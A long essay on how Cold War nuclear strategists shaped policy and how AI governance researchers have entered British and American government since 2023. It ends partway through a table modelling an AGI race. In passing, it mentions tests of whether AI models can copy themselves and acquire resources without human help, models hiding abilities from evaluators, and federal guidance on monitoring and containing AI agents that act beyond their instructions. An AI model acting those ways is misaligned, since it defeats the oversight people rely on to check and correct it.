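This was a plan for a first strike, and its author had spent the previous autumn in the Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control. The low estimate of Soviet missiles that arrived later that month made such a strike look more feasible. The National Security Archive's introduction to a 2001 article by the journalist Fred Kaplan notes that Kennedy and key White House officials briefly considered a limited first strike against military targets if the crisis turned violent, but they dropped the idea.

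McNamara described the revised war plan to NATO ministers in Athens in May 1962, in a secret speech that Kaufmann had helped to write. The president would now have several options, starting with an attack on Soviet nuclear forces. Kaufmann's part is easy to trace, so the strategists clearly affected this decision. But making Soviet forces the first target went against arms control theory. If vulnerable American forces endangered the Soviet Union, then vulnerable Soviet forces endangered the United States, so the theory implied that perhaps SAC shouldn't aim at them at all. Most senior officers thought the theory odd for this reason, according to Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes.

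Its practical effect was also smaller than McNamara's speeches suggested. Even the limited options required very large attacks. Within about two years, McNamara was basing the size of American forces on a simpler standard, the ability to destroy a large share of the Soviet Union's people and industry after absorbing a Soviet first strike. He changed the standard partly because the Air Force was using counterforce to justify more missiles.

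### Schelling's Berlin memo

While Kaufmann was working on how to fight a large nuclear war, Schelling was thinking about how to use a few weapons. Since 1958 Khrushchev had been threatening to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end the Western powers' right to keep troops in West Berlin. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and Soviet forces around it far outnumbered any the West could send. Kennedy asked Dean Acheson, who had been Truman's secretary of state, for a plan. *Report by Dean Acheson* said that the president first had to decide whether he would accept nuclear war rather than give in, because threatening it without having decided would be a bluff and might end in disaster.

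On 5 July 1961 Schelling wrote a paper, "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis". He thought the Soviets would not believe an early threat of all-out nuclear war, and he found it hard to imagine the United States accepting defeat after losing a conventional battle. He thought using nuclear weapons to win the battle would not help, because the fighting would either pause or grow into general war, and in either case the number of Soviet tanks destroyed would matter little.

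Gavin's essay and the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior* both describe the steps Schelling recommended. If the Soviets closed the routes to Berlin, Kennedy should send a small force along the motorway from West Germany. If it met resistance, he should use a few nuclear weapons, possibly including one on Soviet territory, while sending messages to Moscow and visibly holding back the rest. He should choose the targets for their effect on Soviet leaders. "Destroying the target is incidental to the message the detonation conveys," Schelling wrote. The Soviets might reply in kind, so American officials should study in advance how to interpret and answer a Soviet explosion.

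The paper went to Kennedy for the weekend of 21 July, which he spent at Hyannis Port, Massachusetts. The covering *Memorandum for the President* (1961), probably by Bundy, recommended it as "very intelligent". It added that if Kennedy found the paper persuasive, he would want the Defense Department to start work, because the department's only option beyond conventional war was still a "hideous jump" to a single massive attack. Bundy noted on Schelling's paper that it had made a "deep impression" on the president. This is good evidence that Kennedy read it, but it doesn't show whether he was persuaded or appalled.

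The same packet contained a CIA estimate that stronger NATO conventional forces would make the American nuclear threat more credible to the Soviets. A few days later Kennedy announced another $3.2 billion for defence, most of it for conventional forces, so his first response was closer to the CIA's conclusion than to Schelling's plan.

Nitze thought Schelling's proposal could not work. He said later that each side might answer with more weapons ("If 3 used, they might use 6; then you hit them with 12") until someone decided that the point was to gain the advantage of a first strike. He called it "a mug's game". On 10 October he told Kennedy that using a few weapons would greatly increase the Soviet temptation to launch a major attack. He openly disagreed with McNamara, saying that if the United States was moving toward using nuclear weapons at all, it should seriously consider making the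 first strategic strike itself.

Schelling's idea nevertheless reached official policy on 23 October, when Kennedy approved National Security Action Memorandum 109, which Nitze had drafted. It was a graduated list of responses to a Soviet blockade of the city. Selective nuclear attacks, meant to show that the United States was willing to use nuclear weapons, came near the end, before general war. The CIA's *Probable Soviet and Other Reactions to Certain US Military Measures* (1961), completed the same day, assessed how Moscow and the allies might react to such attacks. Khrushchev had dropped his deadline six days earlier, so the list could not have frightened him into retreating. Schelling may not have been the only source of the option of selective attacks, since many people in Washington were looking for something between surrender and all-out war, but he had put it to the president three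 months before Kennedy approved the list.

### Bargaining with the risk of war

The memo applied a general theory that Schelling had begun in *The Strategy of Conflict* and later developed in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The 1966 book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, defines diplomacy as bargaining in which each side partly controls what the other wants. Schelling thought governments could also bargain with military force. They could hurt an enemy, or threaten to, either to deter it from doing something or to make it do something. He called the second use "compellence". If all-out war was too terrible to threaten convincingly, a government could take a step that created some risk of it. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

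A simple calculation with illustrative values shows how this could work. The Soviet Union would gain 10 by taking West Berlin, the United States would lose 15 if the city fell, and each would lose 100 in a general war. Each side is considering a step that carries a risk *r* of general war, and expects the other to give way if war does not follow.

- The Soviet Union presses on if 10 × (1 − *r*) − 100*r* is greater than 0, that is, if *r* is below about 9 per cent.
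- The United States stands firm if 100*r* is less than 15, that is, if *r* is below 15 per cent.

An all-out attack makes *r* 100 per cent. The United States would not accept that for Berlin, so threatening one is not credible. The United States can accept a step that makes *r* 12 per cent, but the Soviet Union cannot, so the Soviets should back down.

Nitze's objection is consistent with the same numbers. Suppose each exchange of nuclear warning shots carries only a 5 per cent risk of general war. Both sides can accept that, so each fires once more, hoping the other will stop. After ten exchanges the combined chance of general war is about 40 per cent, although no single exchange went over either side's limit. The calculation also assumes that both governments estimate *r* correctly and know what the other has at stake, which would be hard in the first hours of a nuclear war.

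Gavin sees a conflict between this theory and the one in *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Schelling was writing at nearly the same time. *Strategy and Arms Control* aims to remove the risk of an unwanted war, while this theory uses that risk to win a dispute. Trachtenberg found the same conflict in the work of the other leading strategists, who thought all-out war absurd but still wanted political benefits from threatening it. The conflict had a practical basis because the United States had to threaten to use nuclear weapons first to protect West Berlin and Western Europe, and perfect stability would have made that threat hard to believe.

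The two ideas are less contradictory if both sides have protected forces. A government that is sure it can retaliate doesn't need to answer one explosion with all its weapons, so a warning shot is less likely to start a general war. But in the summer of 1961 the Soviet Union had only a few exposed missiles. Its leaders could easily have mistaken an explosion on their territory for the start of an American first strike, and they would have lost those missiles by waiting. The balance was unstable by Schelling's own definition, and his proposal was most dangerous in such a situation. He may not have known in July how weak the Soviet missile force was, since the lower estimate came two months later.

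### The bombing of North Vietnam

The government tried compellence on a large scale in Vietnam. John McNaughton, Schelling's friend and by then Nitze's successor as assistant secretary, helped plan the bombing of North Vietnam that began in March 1965. The aim was to make the government in Hanoi stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam, not to destroy North Vietnam's army. The planners meant to increase the bombing in steps, so that Hanoi would see how much it still had to lose. Gavin calls the campaign one of the worst and most tragic military operations in American history and traces it to Schelling's ideas through McNaughton.

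The bombing went on, with pauses, until late 1968, and Hanoi did not give up. One possible reason, based on the Berlin calculation, is that the method works when the side making the threat has more at stake, and Hanoi cared far more about uniting Vietnam than Washington did about keeping it divided. Even if Hanoi had stopped helping the insurgents, it would have had difficulty proving it. Kaplan reports in his history of the nuclear strategists that when McNaughton consulted Schelling in 1964, they struggled to think of a suitable demand. According to Kaplan, Schelling expected the bombing to succeed within about three weeks or not at all.

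Schelling probably affected the form of the campaign more than the decision to start it. President Johnson feared that heavier bombing would lead China to enter the war, as it had in Korea, and that a larger war would endanger his domestic programme. Either fear could have led him to bomb gradually without any theory. McNaughton could use the theory to describe a cautious compromise as a strategy. *Arms and Influence* appeared only in 1966, so McNaughton must have learned the ideas from Schelling's earlier work and their conversations.

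In the book, Schelling also considered using the method in a larger war, against China. He wrote that a coercive attack there would raise the question of nuclear weapons, which might be more decisive and would suit a more serious dispute.

### How much did the strategists cause?

The table shows the time from an early paper to each decision and to May 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement limiting offensive missiles.

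| Policy | Early paper or proposal | Decision | Time to decision | Time to May 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected forces | RAND base study, April 1954 | Kennedy's budget message, March 1961 | 6 years 11 months | 18 years 1 month |
| Flexible war plan | Kaufmann's essay on deterrence, November 1954 | McNamara's Athens speech, May 1962 | 7 years 6 months | 17 years 6 months |
| Coded locks | Iklé's memorandum, October 1958 | Kennedy's order, June 1962 | 3 years 8 months | 13 years 7 months |
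| Arms control agency | Humphrey's *Daedalus* essay, September 1960 | Act of Congress, September 1961 | 1 year | 11 years 8 months |
| Hotline | Schelling's *Daedalus* essay, September 1960 | Agreement with Moscow, June 1963 | 2 years 9 months | 11 years 8 months |
| Limited test ban | Nehru's appeal, April 1954 | Treaty, August 1963 | 9 years 4 months | 18 years 1 month |

These figures depend on the starting point chosen, especially for the war plan, because Kaufmann's 1954 essay did not contain the 1962 options. A short interval also doesn't prove that a paper caused a decision. The interval is shortest for Humphrey's essay because Congress was already interested. The locks were adopted quickly because they were cheap and Kennedy could order them without Soviet agreement.

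Adler makes the largest claim for the experts. He calls them an epistemic community, a network that shared beliefs about cause and effect and a common policy aim, and that governments accepted as an authority. He argues that American officials chose the community's ideas from several competing ones, made them the basis for negotiation, and spread them to the Soviet Union. He concedes that the community was really a collection of factions. In 1961 Kaysen was planning a first strike and Nitze was recommending that the president consider one, which suggests that the community was loose even for a collection of factions.

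His best evidence is the ABM Treaty. Defending cities against missiles seems natural, so few governments would have thought of banning such defences without a theory that they were dangerous. Wiesner had proposed a ban in 1960. Soviet leaders at first disagreed. They displayed what looked like an interceptor missile in a parade in November 1964, and in June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected McNamara's argument that defences would speed up the arms race.

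American scientists had been making this argument to Soviet colleagues in private. Jack Ruina, an engineer at MIT, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence at a 1964 meeting of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides. A smaller Soviet-American study group began the following year and continued for ten years. Soviet officials had heard the argument many times before they accepted it in the treaty.

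The Soviets had other reasons to sign, several of which Adler himself lists. They believed the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted recognition as equals, and hoped to save money and improve relations with the West. Gavin points out that President Nixon wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the theory of stability. But in 1969 Congress had nearly refused to pay for a missile defence after scientists testified against it. The strategist Herman Kahn, who supported the system, complained that about ninety per cent of the scientists who usually spoke in public on defence opposed it. The experts could therefore influence the treaty without changing Nixon's mind.

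The historian Bruce Kuklick was much more sceptical. In *Blind Oracles* (2006) he argued that defence intellectuals mostly gave officials justifications for what those officials already wanted to do. The number of Minuteman missiles supports his view, since it depended on campaign promises and Air Force demands as well as analysis. Vietnam also supports it to some extent. The locks do not support it, because Kennedy overrode the Joint Chiefs' judgement and paid for equipment that changed how troops handled their weapons.

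The political scientist Michael Desch takes a position between Kuklick's and Adler's. In *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End*, a chapter of his book on social science and national security, he argues that academic strategists had important but usually indirect effects. They gave presidents and senior officials a way of thinking about nuclear confrontations, and had less effect on doctrine and operational plans. He thinks they later reached a dead end because they preferred logical rigour and sophisticated methods to practical problems. The Berlin memo mostly fits his account, since it impressed Kennedy but added to a list of options that nobody used. Kaufmann's work on the war plan is an exception, because it changed both the doctrine and the plan.

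Trachtenberg and Gavin argue that the quarrels between the governments mattered more than the weapons. Their case is strongest for 1963, when the understanding over Germany and Berlin calmed relations. The United States still had a large nuclear advantage then, which the theory of stability treated as dangerous. Relations worsened in the later 1970s, after both sides had acquired protected forces and signed treaties to limit them. Gavin is careful not to claim that stability caused the decline.

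The political explanation is less useful for measures that one government could take alone. A settlement over Berlin would not have put a lock on a bomb in Italy, and the political explanation does not show why the United States built missiles to survive an attack. It also explains why the two governments wanted an agreement in 1972 better than it explains why they chose to give up most of their missile defences. Neither the German question nor the desire for better relations required them to do that.

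## How AI governance researchers have entered government since 2023

The nuclear strategists who entered government in 1961 mostly joined existing departments. AI governance researchers, who study how governments and companies should manage the risks of advanced AI, have more often joined new offices created for this work. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Hardly any civil servants could do this testing, so both governments recruited from the companies that built the models and the small research groups that studied their dangers.

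### The British institute

In June 2023, the British government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair a taskforce on frontier AI with £100 million to spend. Two months earlier, Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* that companies were racing toward "God-like AI" and should slow down. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in AI companies that built large models or safety tools for them. In the taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth wrote that his department had employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

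The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November. In May 2024, when AISI had more than 30 technical staff in London, the government announced that it would open an office in San Francisco, close to the main AI companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford, and then worked on governance at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Geoffrey Irving, who became research director, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. His field was alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend.

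In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. Its ties to the rest of the government also grew closer. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. Leung now also serves as the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

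AISI seems to be good at finding flaws in models and reporting them to the companies, though it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their main models of mid-2026, and found that both companies listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none discovered by its American counterpart. The comparison covers only what the companies chose to publish, so the American body may have reported other flaws privately.

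### The American institute becomes CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in President Biden's White House, became its first director in February 2024. The EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* gives the institute's initial budget as $10 million.

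The US AI Safety Institute's best-known recruit was Paul Christiano, who became its head of AI safety in April 2024. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and had helped develop the now standard method of training them on human judgements of their answers. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose staff were among the first to test whether a model could copy itself and acquire money and computing power without human help. The team that ran those tests later became a separate organisation, METR.

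VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over Christiano's appointment because they feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or effort, and many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious risks. Christiano took the post anyway and still held it in July 2026.

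Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. In June, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". In March 2026 CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented slides listing its priorities as spreading American AI at home, promoting it abroad, tracking competition with China, helping Americans deploy AI securely and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026).

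The testing changed less than the priorities. Developers give CAISI models before public release, often with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that evaluators can measure what the models could do if misused. Experts from other agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), can take part. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI that allowed testing in classified settings. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

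### From think tanks to the White House

Researchers from think tanks began moving into the White House before either institute existed. Jason Matheny, the first director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), joined Biden's White House in 2021 and left the next year to run RAND, where Wohlstetter had once worked. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, directed technology policy at the National Security Council until January 2025. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had worked at CSET, became the White House's special adviser on AI in 2023.

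RAND also influenced policy from outside government. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND researchers had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the government about their largest models and the results of safety tests.

This route narrowed under Trump. Dean Ball, a policy writer from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, worked on the AI Action Plan at the White House for several months in 2025. The more powerful advisers were David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who came from venture capital. By June 2026 Sacks had moved to an advisory council and Krishnan was about to leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* named four people now in charge of AI policy, none of whom had been an AI researcher: Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and the economic adviser Ryan Baasch.

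The table lists the main people in these moves, with the later heads of CAISI.

| Person | Earlier work | Post | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investor | Chair of the British taskforce, then of AISI | June 2023 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI; Centre for the Governance of AI | Chief technology officer, AISI | Joined in 2023 |
| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown University and CSET | White House special adviser on AI | 2023 |
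| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser | Director, US AI Safety Institute | February 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI; Alignment Research Center | Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute | April 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind; OpenAI | Research director, AISI | 2024 |
| Collin Burns | OpenAI; Anthropic | Director, CAISI | April 2026, for four days |
| Chris Fall | Energy Department | Director, CAISI | April to July 2026 |
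| Arvind Raman | Purdue University; director of NIST | Acting director, CAISI | July 2026 |

### Fellowships and reserves

More junior researchers often enter government through placement programs. The best known is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Remco Zwetsloot, a former CSET researcher, co-founded in 2022. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Congressional offices have small staff budgets, so they have good reason to accept experts whose salaries come from outside.

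In June 2026 Horizon announced the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, a faster scheme for placing experienced people in federal offices. Its guide for applicants, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, shows how quickly those offices were changing. The Treasury, which had played almost no part in AI policy six months earlier, now had two major assignments. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, also had new duties but had lost about a third of its staff in a year.

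The government was also setting up its own schemes. Tech Force, begun in 2025, brings in technologists for limited terms. In a security memorandum of June 2026, Trump told the federal personnel office to create a reserve of vetted outside experts whom agencies could call on.

Such a reserve would address a problem that LawAI, a research organisation on law and AI, described in a report on how the government could find experts in an emergency. Even the faster ways of hiring usually take three to six months, and the highest security clearances can take more than a year. Many AI experts working in America cannot get a clearance because they are not citizens. One of the faster mechanisms lets an outside employer share the cost of lending someone to the government, but it excludes for-profit companies, which employ many of the best candidates. Another lets company employees work as consultants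 but bars them from work that an agency's regular staff already do.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI, but he held the job for only four days. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and part of his research was about how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The department and the press disagree about what happened. According to the official account, reported in the Daily Signal article *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department selected someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An official thanked him and gave no reason. The trade publication MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

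Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a risk to the military supply chain. The Post's explanation therefore seems likely, and the department offered no other. If it is correct, Burns lost the job because of the same experience that qualified him for it.

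His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had no recent connection to an AI company.

### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. Under the order, companies could voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 30 days before a wider release. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA would develop a classified test of how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order required only that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, be consulted, although CAISI had been testing models since 2024, first under its old name.

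A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its tests while the government carried out the executive order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials, who included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were worried that people might use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. According to the Journal, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

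Companies, researchers and Congress need some way to learn what the government found. There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker, but a summary can leave out the method.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made a similar case in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd praised the NSA and agreed that the government had to protect critical infrastructure, but he pointed out that CAISI's public reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible.

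CAISI still published some assessments. On 17 July NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. Later that month CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Either officials had relaxed the order or it had never applied to Chinese models. In early December, NIST's page listing its AI work included two guidance documents from the autumn but no model evaluation from after July.

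The administration showed in mid-June how little it depended on CAISI. Lutnick used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the company took both models down. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations barely influenced the decision, which resulted from a struggle among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders. CAISI's evaluators had the relevant knowledge, but nobody in the government or the companies was legally required to listen to them.

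### Fall's resignation and the second letter

Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, but in April a department spokesman had called Fall the "next Director" without mentioning a limited term. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. He had previously been dean of engineering at Purdue University. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks.

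On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna asked why the administration had removed Burns and Fall, why CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements, and why officials had blocked CAISI's reports. He also complained that CAISI's recent evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which CAISI was supposed to study under the administration's own AI Action Plan. He asked for answers by 1 September.

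Khanna wrote that public reports showed the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. The evidence was stronger for Burns, because the Axios story Khanna cited described Fall's departure as a resignation.

### A new name and a new chain of command

In the autumn Trump adopted "Super Intelligence", or SI, as his term for all artificial intelligence, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's responsibilities include running unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

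On 4 October Trump announced a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. A month later two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the AP story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Raman was still acting director, more than three months after the department had promised a successor.

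The same story was too broad in saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In October NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gave companies ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, do something they were not told to do. It advised companies to monitor their agents for unexpected activity, check that the monitors work, preserve evidence and notify the government. After an incident, they should verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume. AI safety researchers had worried about such failures for years, but none of the five priorities in Kane's slides had mentioned them directly.

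On 24 November the centre asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much a model improves someone's ability to do a task, such as planning a cyberattack. The centre was therefore still telling companies how to test models, though it had published few recent results of its own.

### Money

The American centre has always been small. Its regular appropriation in 2026 was $10 million, the same as its reported first budget. Transformer puts its total funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan.

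By that count, AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. ABC News compares only the regular appropriation and puts the British budget at about eight times that amount. The first comparison implies a British budget of a little under $90 million a year and the second about $80 million, so they agree fairly well.

Members of Congress have proposed closing part of this gap. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million for the centre. Another bill, which a House committee considered in June, would authorise $20 million and establish the centre in law, making it harder for a president to abolish or ignore. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger centre.

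### Evaluators inside the companies

Some researchers examine frontier models without joining a government. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. It compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports.

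OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR grew out of the team that Christiano assembled before he joined the government. He now works in an office that depends on voluntary agreements with the companies, while METR's staff work inside two of them and can publish what they find. In 2026 METR's staff probably had more freedom to inform the public than he did. They had less protection than bank examiners, because examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away.

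The White House has promised a third group of outsiders, who will audit the AI companies. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each company will choose its own auditor. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

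### Scarce expertise

The argument for bringing these researchers into government is that hardly anyone else can do the work. A chemist can assess whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work, but testing a model also requires someone who knows how to get past its safeguards and how to tell whether it is hiding an ability. People learn these skills mostly by working with frontier models, and most people who have them work for AI companies. LawAI found that the government had only small, overstretched teams with such skills, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employed hundreds of safety and security researchers.

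Some of those who make this argument have a stake in it. Horizon recruits fellows, so it benefits when officials believe there is a shortage. Transformer, which considers CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington, says its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large supporter of AI safety research. The companies' documents are better evidence, because a company gains little by publishing flaws that AISI found in its product. The NSA has plenty of technical experts, however, so the shortage is probably worse in AI than in cybersecurity.

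### Funders and former employers

Critics of the movement have focused on its funding. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had also given $55 million to start CSET, more than $15 million to RAND in 2023, and grants to Christiano's research centre.

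The critics Bordelon quoted feared that the fellows would draw attention to distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also thought that licences for advanced AI, which some in the network favoured, would protect large companies from smaller competitors. Horizon denied that it was promoting any particular policy.

Officials also leave government for AI companies. Kelly and Chhabra both joined Anthropic after leaving in 2025. An official who hopes to work for a company later may treat it gently now, and rules about selling shares do not prevent that. Those rules can also keep good people out, because many AI researchers hold stock options in their employers and would have to give them up for what might be only a few months of public service.

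AISI's record suggests that its recruits from AI companies are not protecting their former employers. Its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its staff have found flaws in OpenAI's models. The concern about priorities is harder to dismiss, because when both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, work on cyberattacks and biological weapons continued, while Britain dropped bias from AISI's remit. But elected governments made those changes, and Trump's had little sympathy for the researchers or their funders. The researchers' interest in extreme dangers happened to suit ministers who cared about national security.

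Removing people with ties to one company did not end the industry's influence. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on the president's science and technology council. Burns would at least have had to follow the government's conflict-of-interest rules every working day, and the public would have known where he used to work.

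## Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

The professors and economists who joined Kennedy in 1961 disagreed about a great deal, but they agreed that both sides are safer if neither can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to retaliate. AI researchers have proposed several such ideas but agreed on none, and the best-known proposals give opposite advice about how well a country should protect its data centres.

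### What the researchers have offered

| Idea | What it proposes | Government adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Second-strike stability (1961) | Each side protects its weapons well enough to retaliate after an attack | Guided American choices of missiles |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testers measure what a model could do in the wrong hands | Britain and the United States run them |
| Conditional safety commitments | A developer promises certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability | Partial, through laws in California and the European Union |
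| Verification of computing use | Inspectors or devices in chips show where and how large data centres use them | No international agreement |
| Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) | States threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI | None has announced it |
| AGI Rideout | A country prepares to withstand AI-driven shocks and attacks | None has announced it |

Evaluations are the most concrete of the five newer ideas. Many measure uplift. If 10 per cent of novices could plan a cyberattack alone and 25 per cent could do so with the model, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. Success in such a test is hard to dispute, but failure is less informative. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, points out that a model may fail a task when it reasons briefly and succeed when it has more computing power to think. RAND could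 specify in 1956 how much blast a bomber shelter should withstand, but nobody can yet set a comparable upper limit on what a model can do.

An official who knows that a model provides an uplift of 15 points also needs a rule for deciding whether to delay it. Conditional commitments supply one, because a company announces in advance which safeguards it will add before going further if a model reaches a certain level of ability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such thresholds, but each company sets its own. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Such conditional restraint resembles the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, but governments could detect most large nuclear tests from abroad, while a company cannot easily see how a rival is training a model.

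Verification would address that problem. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which use so much electricity and give off so much heat that a large data centre is hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest checking the location of chips and inspecting data centres with the help of AI. They describe work on these methods as early but promising.

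Counting chips is easier than finding out what they are being used for. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors would face the ambiguity that Wohlstetter saw in aerial photographs of bombers. A limit on computing would also weaken as methods improved. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after two years a data centre a quarter of the permitted size could do what had once required the full amount.

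### When would two countries hold back?

Schelling used a simple game to analyze when two frightened governments would attack. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, uses one to analyze when two countries would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In the model, each country either develops AGI at a baseline speed or accelerates by giving less attention to risk. The paper finds that countries are likely to race when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived danger, and that cooperation becomes more stable when the danger is greater.

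A simplified version with invented values shows why. The country that reaches AGI first gains 10 and the other gains 2. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first, so its average gain is 6. If only one accelerates, it gets there first. Acceleration by either country creates a danger that reduces both countries' gains by the same amount. The table shows one country's results.

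| Cost of the danger | Both cautious | Races alone | Cautious while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 3 |
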